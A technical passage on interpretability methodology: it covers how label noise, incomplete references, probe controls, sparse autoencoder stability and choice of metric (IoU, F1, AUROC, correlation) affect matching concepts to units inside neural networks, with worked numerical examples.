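Continuous scoring is also biased, because it treats a matcher's confidence as equivalent to a share of votes. In 2013, the matcher YAM++ ranked first of 15 under the original and discrete scoring, but last under continuous scoring. It often gave confidences of only 0.5 to 0.75, even to matches with identical names.

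The same approach works for labels on individual inputs. If seven of ten raters see a request for medical advice in a message, its label can be 0.7. But a label of 0.7 could mean either that the message is a boundary case or that three raters were careless. Asking the raters to explain their answers might show which is true.

### When the reference is incomplete

People in the conference study voted only on matches already in the reference, so their votes could remove matches but not add them. A correct match that the original compilers overlooked therefore still counts as a mistake.

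Suppose two vocabularies have 100 true correspondences and the reference lists 80 of them. A matcher proposes 90, of which 81 are correct, so its true precision is 0.90 and its true recall is 0.81. If the 20 correspondences are missing at random, the reference will contain about 65 of the 81. The measured precision is then 65/90, or 0.72, while recall stays at 65/80, or 0.81.

However, people who compile the reference list are more likely to overlook difficult correspondences. If the matcher found 75 of the 80 listed correspondences and only six of the 20 missing ones, its measured precision would be 0.83, which is too low, and its measured recall would be 0.94, which is too high.

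OAEI's knowledge graph track, which matches data from fan wikis, has only a partial list of correct matches. It therefore counts a proposed match as wrong only if it conflicts with a listed one, for example by linking a character to a different character from the one listed. This rule assumes that every entity has exactly one counterpart, so it would not suit a network in which several units share a concept.

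Image labels can be similarly incomplete. If annotators labelled a photograph "dog" and ignored the ball beside it, a unit that correctly responds to balls would appear to make a mistake. A researcher has to know whether annotators looked for a concept before treating a missing label as a negative.

### When validators make mistakes

Asking a person to check doubtful matches seems like an obvious improvement, but it can make the result worse. OAEI's interactive track tests this with a simulated validator, a program that looks up the right answer in the reference and then gives the wrong one at a set rate. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues report these results for ALIN on the conference ontologies:

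| Validator | "Yes" answers that are right | "No" answers that are right | Precision | Recall | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.647 | 0.685 | 0.665 |
| 0% error | 100% | 100% | 0.903 | 0.703 | 0.790 |
| 10% error | 56% | 98.9% | 0.744 | 0.676 | 0.708 |
| 20% error | 35.5% | 96.7% | 0.631 | 0.640 | 0.635 |
| 30% error | 23.6% | 95.0% | 0.537 | 0.618 | 0.574 |

ALIN does better with a validator that has a 10% error rate than with no validator, but worse with one that has a 20% error rate. When the validator's error rate is 30%, fewer than a quarter of its "yes" answers are right.

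The figures imply that only about 12% of the matches ALIN asks about are correct. At the 30% error rate, it asked about 523 matches, so roughly 62 were correct and 461 were wrong. The validator would accept about 43 of the correct ones and 138 of the wrong ones. Most of the accepted matches would be wrong because ALIN asks about so many more wrong matches than correct ones, which is an example of the base-rate effect.

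LogMap is less vulnerable to validator errors. It sent only 246 matches to the validator, of which about a fifth were correct. Its F-measure fell from 0.723 with a perfect validator to 0.68 with a 30% error rate, just below the 0.686 it reached with no validator. Unlike the simulated validator, real people would not make mistakes at random, and they would probably make more on boundary cases.

In LogMapLLM, a language model replaces the validator in checking LogMap's doubtful matches. Lushnei and colleagues tested this with five commercial models and six prompts on nine matching tasks. The best combination was Gemini 2.5 Flash with a plainly worded question that included synonyms and a broader category for each term. On average, it accepted 82% of the correct matches and rejected 73% of the wrong ones, performing about as well as a simulated validator with a 20% error rate. LogMap's average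 precision rose from 0.811 to 0.851 and its recall fell from 0.691 to 0.683, which raised the F-measure from 0.737 to 0.749.

This modest gain depended on a favourable mix of questions, in which about half of the doubtful matches were correct. At that rate, about 76% of the model's "yes" answers would be right, compared with only about 29% at ALIN's rate of 12%.

A model's ability to reject wrong matches therefore matters most for rare concepts, and it varied greatly between models. On the anatomy task, Gemini 1.5 Flash accepted 99% of the correct matches but rejected only 32% of the wrong ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 74% of the wrong ones. Current models may do better, but a researcher would have to measure this for the concept in question.

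### How label noise limits the score

Even a perfect unit will get a poor score if the labels are noisy. Suppose 500 of 10,000 messages ask for medical advice and a unit fires on exactly those 500. A labeller misses 10% of the real requests and wrongly marks 2% of the other messages as requests.

| | Labelled present | Labelled absent |
|---|---|---|
| Unit fires | 450 | 50 |
| Unit does not fire | 190 | 9,310 |

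The intersection over union (IoU) is 0.65, which is the 450 messages that the unit and the labeller both mark divided by the 690 that at least one of them marks. The F1 score is 2 × 450 / (500 + 640), or 0.79. Someone who saw only these scores might conclude that the unit represents the concept imperfectly, even though all the errors are the labeller's.

The limit depends on how common the concept is. With the same labeller, a perfect unit would have an IoU of 0.88 if half of the messages were requests for medical advice, but only 0.30 if 1% were. A score of 0.6 could therefore be poor for a common concept, while even a perfect unit could not reach it for a rare one.

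A single crowd worker would do much worse. If the worker answers wrongly 13% of the time, whether or not the concept is present, a unit that matches the concept perfectly has an IoU of only 0.25 when the concept appears in 5% of examples. More raters help, but a majority vote doesn't account for how rare the concept is. Oikarinen and colleagues instead combine the answers using Bayes' rule, starting in one version from a 1% chance that the concept is present. With a 13% error rate, one "yes" raises that chance to 6%, two to 31% and three to 75%. This assumes the raters make their mistakes independently.

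Noise can also inflate a unit's score. If a language model wrongly labels every message that mentions a symptom as a request for medical advice, a unit that fires on symptoms will match the labels perfectly, and the correct unit will get a lower score. This seems especially likely if the labelling model resembles the network under study.

### Correcting the labels with a small trusted sample

A researcher who cannot afford careful labels for every input can collect them for a few hundred and use those to estimate the cheap labeller's mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

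true share = (labelled share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of real positives that the labeller marks, and specificity is the share of real negatives that it leaves unmarked. In the example they are 0.90 and 0.98. The labeller marks 640 of the 10,000 messages, or 6.4%, and the formula gives (0.064 − 0.02) / 0.88 = 5%, the true share of positives.

A researcher can correct a unit's score by applying the formula separately to the messages on which the unit fires and those on which it doesn't. The labeller marks 90% of the first group, which the formula corrects to 100%, and 2% of the second, which the formula corrects to 0%, so the corrected IoU is 1.

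The result is only as accurate as the estimated error rates. For a rare concept, specificity matters most. In a trusted sample of 200 negatives, a 2% error rate means four mistakes, but chance could easily produce six, and the formula would then give a true share of requests of 3.9% instead of 5%. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten trusted examples of each kind, then collecting more of whichever kind would reduce the uncertainty most. Here, nearly all the additional examples should be negatives.

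*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the labeller is weak, because the denominator is then close to zero. It also warns against using one set of error rates to compare several models. A similar problem arises in the example if the labeller's mistakes are concentrated on health-related messages, where the unit is also more likely to fire. The researcher then needs separate error rates for the two groups.

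Prediction-powered inference, which Halterman and Keith recommend, avoids estimating the two error rates. A person labels a random sample of the messages, and the researcher calculates how much higher the model's rate is than the person's in that sample, then subtracts the difference from the model's overall rate. If the model marks 32 of 500 sampled messages and the person marks 25, the difference is 1.4 percentage points, which corrects an overall rate of 6.4% to 5%. Lee and colleagues show that this method can be biased when the sample comes from a different population, while the older formula remains valid as long as the model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

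Neither correction can fix a vague specification. Halterman and Keith simulated a study of how peaceful protests affect an outcome such as voting, with 10,000 labels from a language model and 1,000 from experts. The corrected estimates were right on average when the codebook excluded violent events. They were biased when the codebook didn't mention violence, however accurately the model followed it, because the experts had followed the same incomplete codebook.

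## Choosing which parts of the model to compare

Once the examples have labels, a researcher has to choose which quantities inside the network to compare with them. A language model has dozens of layers with thousands of neurons each, and any weighted sum of a layer's neurons is also a candidate, so nobody can check them all. The usual candidates differ mainly in how much researchers use the labels to construct them, which affects how strong the evidence from a good match is.

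| Unit | How to obtain it | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Read it directly from the network | Nothing to train | Often responds to several unrelated things |
| Difference of means | Subtract average activations | Needs few examples | Includes anything else that differs between the groups |
| Probe | Train a classifier on the labels | Usually the most accurate | Finds something for almost any concept |
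| SAE latent | Train an SAE without labels, then select a latent | Less likely to match by accident | The concept may have no latent |

### Neurons and directions

Neurons take the least work to use as candidates, but they usually aren't the best ones. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet first published in 2024, compared 100 random neurons with 100 random SAE latents and found the latents significantly easier to interpret on average. *CADENCE* (2026) studied a network for reading electrocardiograms and found that the best latent did at least as well as the best single activation for almost every medical concept.

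The simplest way to build a direction from labels is to average the activations over the positive examples and subtract the average over the negative ones. Suppose three neurons have average activations of 3, 1 and 2 on requests for medical advice, and 1, 1 and 0 on other messages. The direction is (2, 0, 2). A new message with activations 3, 5 and 1 scores 2 × 3 + 0 × 5 + 2 × 1 = 8. The average request scores 10 and the average other message scores 2, so the new message looks more like a request. The second neuron doesn't affect the score, because its average is the same in both groups.

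If the requests also tend to be longer than the other messages, the direction will partly measure length. *Retrieval is Enough* reduces this problem by using 25 pairs of sentences that differ only in the concept.

A single direction may not capture a concept with many varieties, such as "animal". In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) compared ten ways of locating six such concepts in four language models. They pushed each model's activations towards points in the regions these methods found, then checked whether the resulting text was about the concept and covered its varieties. Regions with several dimensions covered more varieties than single directions. However, much of the advantage came from starting at the average activation for the concept instead of at zero, so the extra dimensions may matter less than the comparison suggests.

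Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a unit has a separate activation on each one. To get one number per message, a researcher can take the last activation, the average or the maximum. The average may be too low to reveal a unit that fires on a single phrase, and one stray activation can determine the maximum.

### Probes and their controls

With enough weights, a probe can separate almost any two groups of examples. If a layer has 2,304 activations, as in the smallest Gemma 2 model, a linear probe can nearly always reproduce any labels on up to 2,305 inputs, even random ones. Its score on those training examples is therefore meaningless. New examples are a better test, but a probe can still do well on them by memorising something that appears in both sets.

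Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much probes memorise. They trained probes to read parts of speech from an early language model called ELMo. They also trained probes on a control task, in which each word had a random tag, so "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared. A probe can only predict these tags by memorising which word has which tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

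| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe was the most accurate on the real task by a tenth of a point, but it was also good at learning random tags, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Considering selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second, possibly because individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer.

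*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control may be much simpler than real language because it gives each word a single tag, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially on an untrained network. Control accuracy therefore depends on the network as well as the probe, so selectivity is safer for comparing two probes on the same layer than for comparing networks.

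A control for a "request for medical advice" probe has to preserve whatever shortcut the probe might take. Giving each message a random label would not do this. Most messages occur only once, so a probe could not reuse labels it had memorised, and even a very flexible probe would score about 50% on new messages. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control that preserves a shortcut for probes that predict success from a model's internal state as it reasons step by step. Such a probe could do well just by recognising how far the reasoning has got, so the control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another. For medical advice, a researcher could shuffle the labels among messages on the same topic, so that a probe would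 have to detect more than the topic to beat the control.

High selectivity is weaker evidence that the network encodes the target property than *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, suggests. A pneumonia probe that recognised the hospital rather than the disease would still easily beat a control with random labels, because the hospital predicts the diagnosis. *Excess Separability* (2026) therefore adds a second control, the best classifier that uses only surface differences between the two groups. For medical advice, this could be a classifier that uses which words a message contains but not their order. If it does as well as the probe, the examples are too easy to show that the network represents anything more than vocabulary.

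Testing the probe on a different kind of example can expose other shortcuts. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how probes trained to recognise true statements failed on negated ones, which suggests they had learned something that was only correlated with truth in the training data. A probe that passes all these tests may still have found information that the model doesn't use, like the patient's sex in the chest X-ray networks.

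### Two early attempts to use ontologies

Two studies from before SAEs became common tried to connect networks directly with ontologies. In *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2021) trained three networks, each to recognise one type of train in simple drawings. They also wrote an ontology that defined the types through concepts such as "passenger car" (a wagon with a circle inside) and "freight train" (a train with at least two freight wagons). They did not use these concepts as labels when training the networks.

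For each of 11 concepts, they trained a small classifier, in effect a probe, on 800 labelled images. Its input was about 10,500 activations from the main network. Concepts that mattered to a network's task were usually the easiest to read from its activations. "Has an open-roof car" didn't matter to any of the three networks' tasks and could not be read from any of them. A large language model has a much broader task, so it probably discards less information, and this kind of failure would be rarer.

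They then searched for smaller sets of activations that would work as well.

| Concept | Activations used at first | Accuracy | Activations after selection | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War train | 10,480 | 97.2% | 4 | 99.3% |
| Mixed train | 10,608 | 94.8% | 14 | 97.5% |
| Freight train | 10,464 | 95.2% | 1,247 | 94.9% |
| Has a freight wagon (same network as freight train) | 10,464 | 96.8% | 2,374 | 96.3% |

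This network's task was to recognise type A, which in the ontology consists of war trains and empty trains. Its final answer alone therefore rules out most trains that aren't war trains, and the classifier only has to separate war trains from empty ones. So the fact that the classifier could identify war trains from four activations doesn't show that the network has a war-train detector.

A reasoning program also used the classifiers' outputs as facts. If an image showed a long train and a freight train, the program could derive that it was type B. For 86% to 94% of the images, depending on the network, every justification the program produced relied only on correctly recognised concepts. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite caution that these justifications are plausible but may not describe how the network reached its answer.

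In *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Massidda and Bacciu (2022) used existing image networks and WordNet, a large dictionary that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. They linked 672 object labels in the Broden image collection to WordNet and used the hierarchy to derive labels for broader concepts. For example, every region labelled "dog" or "cat" also became an example of "animal". This raised the number of concepts to 1,177 without new annotation.

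They compared these concepts with single neurons and with directions trained on the labels. The directions matched better, as one would expect from their training. The best match for a neuron depended heavily on the measure. For one neuron, it was "house" by IoU, with a score of only 0.098, and "bandstand" by recall, with a score of 0.631. Recall doesn't penalize a neuron for firing on things outside the concept. The hierarchy also helped to group neurons with related concepts. Switching off 27 neurons linked to clothing lowered the network's accuracy on clothing stores by 8 percentage points, more than on any other type of scene.

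More recent studies also test a network against an existing hierarchy, but they use SAE latents as the units. O'Reilly and colleagues did this with the conference ontologies, and Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, did it with places and biological species.

### Should the unit be trained or found?

An SAE latent is learned without labels for the concept, so the labels are used only to choose a latent and a threshold. Choosing one of 16,384 latents takes 14 yes-or-no decisions (2¹⁴ = 16,384), and choosing a threshold adds a few more. Training a linear probe on 2,304 activations adjusts 2,305 numbers to fit the labels. The latent is much less likely to fit the labels by accident, so if both match equally well, the latent is better evidence that the concept corresponds to a distinct part of the network's activity.

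A probe and a single SAE latent usually don't match a concept equally well. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) studied a network that predicts protein structures. Probes for two common shapes, helices and strands, had F1 scores of 0.85 and 0.82, while the best single latents had 0.73 and 0.51. A probe trained on all the latents together recovered about 97% of the original probe's F1 in the first part of the network, so the SAE had preserved most of the information but spread it over several latents. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) used a probe on a neutrino physics network to predict errors in a particle's estimated direction, with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the validation tests.

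For these reasons, *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) recommends SAEs mainly for discovering concepts that nobody has specified. Someone who already has a concept and labels will usually get a better detector from a probe. But a somewhat less accurate latent can reveal more about what the network represents, which is the aim here.

### Do SAEs find the right latents?

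In a real network, nobody knows which features an SAE should find. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) avoided this problem by building artificial activations from 16,384 known features, each with its own direction. They trained several types of SAE with 4,096 latents and scored each latent as a detector of the feature it resembled most. The best type had an average F1 of about 0.88, while probes trained on the true labels reached 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features.

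The SAEs were deliberately too small to give every feature its own latent, because the same is probably true of any SAE trained on a real language model. At least three quarters of the features could not have their own latent. The SAEs that reconstructed the activations most accurately were poor at recovering the features, so a low reconstruction error is no reason to trust an SAE.

For real networks, researchers can at least check whether a second SAE finds the same latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if a latent in the other SAE had similar weights, meaning a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). The SAEs shared only 42% of their latents for Pythia 160M, a small model,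 and 30% for Llama 3 8B, where the SAEs were larger. Some of the unshared latents had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a concept can be missing from an SAE's dictionary because of the random starting weights.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) found more agreement among 96 SAEs for GPT-2, perhaps because the dictionaries were smaller. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. For an older type of SAE, those figures were 81% and 0.3%, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately. The latents that rarely reappeared mostly responded to spelling and punctuation. As a group, they covered almost the same region of the activations each time, as if each SAE had divided that region differently.

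Measuring stability also revealed a failure that automatic descriptions missed. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable, but automatic descriptions of the latents could still score highly. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) likewise found a simple rule for 79% of randomly chosen latents, but only 26% had a rule that passed a test on new tokens.

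Agreement between SAEs can also be misleading if they started from the same weights. Paulo and Belrose learned that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection, had started from the same random seed. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the apparent stability of another method, archetypal SAEs, to shared starting weights.

Peng and colleagues offer a theory of why some latents recur and others don't. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few "atomic" directions from a fixed list:

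f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + … + z_M(x)a_M

where at most K of the coefficients z₁(x), …, z_M(x) are above zero for any input x. They proved that if the inputs are varied enough, any shorter list that describes every activation exactly must use at least 2K directions for some inputs. They also proved that, under further conditions, an SAE too small to hold the whole list still recovers the directions that are most common in its training data.

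The theory's predictions were tested on two models that turn texts into lists of numbers. About 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 latents had a match in each of five larger SAEs. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. The two largest SAE sizes were best at recovering places and species, including broad and narrow categories.

These results make SAEs look more dependable than Paulo and Belrose's figures suggest, at least for common concepts. They don't prove that atomic features exist, because the theorems assume that they do, and different SAEs can learn the same direction even when it mixes several concepts. For example, one latent in the 4,096-latent SAE responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The largest SAE separated these concepts. For a rare concept, the theory supports using a large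 SAE trained on text in which the concept is common.

### Drawing up the list

A researcher could build a candidate list as follows:

1. Divide the labelled examples into three parts: one for training probes and selecting latents, one for comparing the shortlisted units, and one to keep unused for the final error estimate.
2. Choose several layers and a rule for turning the activations on each token into one number per message.
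3. At each layer, compute the difference of means and train a linear probe. Compare the probe with a control that shuffles labels within topics and with a classifier that sees only the words.
4. Search the neurons and at least two SAEs with different random seeds, preferably of different sizes, and keep the best few units from each.
5. Repeat the search for neurons and latents many times with shuffled labels and record the best score each time. A real candidate should beat nearly all of these scores, because each shuffled search had just as many chances to succeed by luck.
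6. Add "no match" to the list, and decide in advance what score a unit needs to beat it, allowing for noise in the labels.

The probe and the best latent are more informative together than separately:

| Probe | Best latent | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Both are strong candidates |
| Good | Poor | The concept is readable, but no single latent matches it |
| Poor | Good | The probe had too few examples, or the latent matched by luck |
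| Poor | Poor | No match in the layers searched |

The third result should be rare with enough data, because for many SAEs a linear probe could simply copy the latent's weights.

A finding of "no match" applies only to the layers and units that the researcher searched. As *Excess Separability* notes, a failed linear probe shows only that the concept is not linearly readable at that point in the network. A small nonlinear probe is a further check that needs little compute, but it may not add much. *Refit the Probe* (2026) studied networks trained on logical tasks such as tracking nested brackets, and found that a nonlinear probe recovered nothing extra where the linear one had done poorly.

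## Measuring how similar a concept and a unit are

To choose among the candidates, a researcher needs a single score for how well each unit's activations match the concept's labels. Different scores can favour different candidates, as with the neuron whose best match was "house" by IoU and "bandstand" by recall.

### Scores from four counts

Most scores start from the same four counts. In the chatbot example, the unit fires on 300 requests for medical advice and on 200 other messages. It does not fire on the other 200 requests for medical advice or on the remaining 9,300 messages.

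| Score | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Inputs where unit and label agree / all inputs | 9,600 / 10,000 = 0.96 |
| Precision | Both / unit fires | 300 / 500 = 0.60 |
| Recall | Both / concept present | 300 / 500 = 0.60 |
| F1 | 2 × both / (unit fires + concept present) | 600 / 1,000 = 0.60 |
| IoU | Both / at least one of the two | 300 / 700 = 0.43 |

The unit's accuracy of 0.96 is only 0.01 higher than that of a unit that never fires, because 9,500 of the messages are not requests. The unit that never fires would have a recall, F1 and IoU of zero. Accuracy is high here mainly because it counts the 9,300 messages that neither contain the concept nor activate the unit, which the other four scores leave out.

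Precision and recall each ignore one kind of mistake. A unit that fires on every message has a recall of 1, and a unit that fires on a single message has a precision of 1 if that message happens to be a request. F1 and IoU count both kinds of mistake, and each can be calculated from the other:

F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU)

F1 rises whenever IoU rises, so the two always rank candidates in the same order. But their averages over several concepts can rank SAEs differently. Suppose one SAE has IoUs of 1 and 0 on two concepts, and another has 0.45 on both. The first has the higher average IoU (0.50 against 0.45), but the second has the higher average F1 (0.62 against 0.50).

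Correlation can use the strength of each activation as well as whether the unit fires:

r = average of (a − ā)(c − c̄) / (sₐ × s_c)

Here a is the activation and c is the label, which is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not. The bars mark averages, and sₐ and s_c are standard deviations, which measure spread. A correlation of 1 means the activation and the label rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. If firing counts as 1 and not firing as 0, the example unit has a correlation of 0.58. The correlation could be quite different with the original activations, and a few very large ones could determine most of it.

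### Scores from a ranking

AUROC and AUPRC need no threshold, because they depend only on how the activations rank the inputs. As in the chest X-ray study, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen request ranks above a randomly chosen message that isn't one, with ties counting as half. The four counts don't determine the AUROC. In the example, they fix the order within about 60% of the 4.75 million possible pairs, so the AUROC could be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.99.

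AUPRC is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall. To calculate it, a researcher goes down the ranking, records the precision at each request, and averages those values.

The two scores can give very different impressions of the same unit. Suppose 500 messages that aren't requests have the highest activations, all 500 requests come next, and the other 9,000 messages come last. Each request ranks above 9,000 of the 9,500 other messages, so the AUROC is 0.95. But no threshold gives a precision above 0.5, and the AUPRC is only 0.31. (A unit with random activations would have an AUPRC of about 0.05, the share of messages that are requests.)

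### Thresholds, tokens and pixels

The other scores depend on where the researcher sets the threshold. The middle row below shows the example unit's scores, and the other two rows show how they might change with a stricter or looser threshold.

| Unit fires on | Requests among them | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2% (200 messages) | 170 | 0.964 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
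| Top 5% (500 messages) | 300 | 0.960 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Top 10% (1,000 messages) | 400 | 0.930 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.36 |

Accuracy is best at the strictest threshold, although the unit then misses two thirds of the requests.

Many studies make every unit fire on the same share of inputs, which limits the score a unit can reach. If a unit fires on 0.5% of inputs and the concept appears in 5%, even a perfect ranking gives an IoU of only 0.1. In general, the IoU can't exceed the smaller of the two shares divided by the larger. Choosing a separate threshold for each candidate avoids this limit but gives every candidate another chance to fit the labels by luck. This is another reason to keep some labelled examples unused until the final score.

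The score also depends on whether the researcher labels individual tokens or whole messages. A unit might fire only on the two tokens "should I" in a 20-token request. If every token in the request is labeled "medical advice", the unit's recall on that message is 0.1. If the researcher labels the whole message and uses the unit's highest activation on it, recall is 1.

Taking the highest activation can also make a unit look worse. Suppose a unit fires on every request but also on a random 1 in 1,000 tokens in other messages. If each message has 100 tokens, the unit will fire at least once in about 9.5% of those other messages. That is roughly 900 false alarms for 500 requests, so its precision is only 0.36.

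### Network Dissection

IoU scoring of neurons goes back to Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, who scored image networks against the Broden collection. Their method treats each neuron as if its job were to mark where a concept appears in a picture:

1. Run all the images through the network and record the neuron's activation at every position.
2. Set the threshold so that the neuron fires at 0.5% of all positions.
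3. Enlarge the map of activations to the size of the image and mark the regions above the threshold.
4. Compare those regions with the labelled pixels for each concept, and calculate one IoU over the whole collection.
5. Give the neuron the concept with the highest IoU, and call it a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.

A cutoff of 0.04 is very low. If the neuron's regions and the concept covered equal areas, they would have to share only about 8% of that area. The cutoff is harder to meet for a large concept, because a neuron that fires on 0.5% of pixels can't have an IoU much above 0.05 with a concept that covers 10% of them. Bau and colleagues found that changing the cutoff changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked. That was enough for comparing networks, as they intended, but an IoU of 0.05 is weak evidence about any particular neuron.

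Even so, the low scores were informative. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 neurons in one layer with 256 random mixtures of them, which together carried the same information. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. If the matches had come only from a lenient cutoff, the mixtures should have detected about as many concepts as the neurons did.

They also showed people 15 images per neuron, with the most active regions highlighted, and asked whether a label described most of those regions. For neurons in the last layer tested that people had already found interpretable, raters accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of human-written labels. This kind of test resembles precision because it includes only regions where the neuron fires strongly, so it can't measure how often the concept appears without the neuron firing.

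### Testing the scores themselves

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 metrics and put evaluation methods from 19 studies into a common framework, which describes each method as a formula applied to a list of the unit's activations and a list of the concept's labels. Methods can differ only in the formula, the source of the labels, the probing dataset, and whether each list entry covers a token, a pixel or a whole input.

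The paper treats the concept as a prediction of when the neuron will fire, so what it calls "recall" is precision in this reference, and vice versa. It also computes AUC and AUPRC in the opposite direction from usual. The results below use the definitions given earlier.

Precision and recall are unreliable on their own. For example, a neuron fires on pets, and the probing dataset has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

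| Proposed concept | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only "pet" has a perfect IoU. "Animal" is too broad but still has perfect precision, and "dog" and "cat" are too narrow but still have perfect recall.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests. The missing labels test randomly removes half of a concept's labels, which makes the concept too narrow for the unit. The extra labels test doubles the number of labels by adding them to random inputs, which makes the concept too broad. A useful score should fall in both tests. When searching for a unit that matches a given concept, missing labels are like a unit that fires too widely, and extra labels are like a unit that fires too rarely.

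Applied to a unit that fires on exactly the 500 requests in the chatbot example, the tests would have these effects:

| Score | Correct labels | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
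| AUPRC | 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on real units from image and language models, and on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. A metric passed if its score fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of the units in every version of the tests. These are the shares of real units for which the score fell:

| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Overall result |
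|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Pass |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Pass |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Pass |
| AUPRC, predicting firing from labels | 95.6% | 99.5% | Pass |
| AUPRC, predicting labels from activations | 99.2% | 95.6% | Borderline |
| AUROC, predicting labels from activations | 52.8% | 99.99% | Fail |
| Precision | 98.7% | 0% | Fail |
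| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fail |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fail |

Apart from precision and recall, the metrics that failed did so mostly because of rare concepts. When half of a concept's labels are missing, a perfect unit's accuracy falls by half the concept's frequency, and its AUROC falls by about a quarter of that frequency. For a concept that appears in one input in 1,000, the drops are only 0.0005 and 0.00025. F1 falls by a third and IoU by half, however rare the concept is. Accuracy and AUROC's insensitivity to missing labels for rare concepts matters a great deal for SAE latents, which are designed to fire rarely.

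The usual form of AUPRC, which predicts the labels from the activations, is borderline only because it failed for simulated units whose concept appeared in half of the inputs. Doubling the number of positive labels for these units marks every input as positive, so any ranking gets a perfect score. This failure is less worrying because it doesn't arise for rare concepts.

Passing both tests doesn't make a metric good, so Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the metrics on neurons with known concepts, mostly from the final layer, where each neuron stands for one of the model's possible answers. They measured how consistently each metric scored correct pairs of neuron and concept above incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing is close to 0. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88. F1 and IoU scored 0.81, and recall was close behind at 0.80 despite failing the missing labels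 test. Precision scored only 0.67. The usual form of AUPRC scored 0.69, perhaps partly because its chance level is higher for common concepts, which makes pairs with different concepts hard to compare. That wouldn't affect comparisons of several units for one concept.

Cosine similarity scored 0.87 but has a serious flaw. Unlike correlation, it doesn't subtract each list's average before multiplying the two lists together, so adding a constant to every activation changes the result. Suppose a unit's activations on three inputs are 0, 0 and 1, and the concept is present only in the third. The cosine similarity is 1. Adding 1 to every activation lowers it to 0.82, while a concept present in all three inputs now gets 0.94. Yet the next layer could cancel the added constant, leaving the network's output unchanged. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to the activations in a bird-recognition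 model, cosine similarity's result in the known-concept comparison fell from 0.90 to 0.04, and no other metric's result changed.

A good metric can also fail because of how researchers choose the inputs. Some studies save money by choosing half of their inputs from those that activate the unit most and the other half at random. Correlation calculated on such a sample failed the extra labels test, because the sample contains too few inputs where the concept is present but the unit is inactive. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains how GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL could score highly and still predict the neurons' firing poorly. Weighting the inputs to correct for the uneven sampling would fix this problem.

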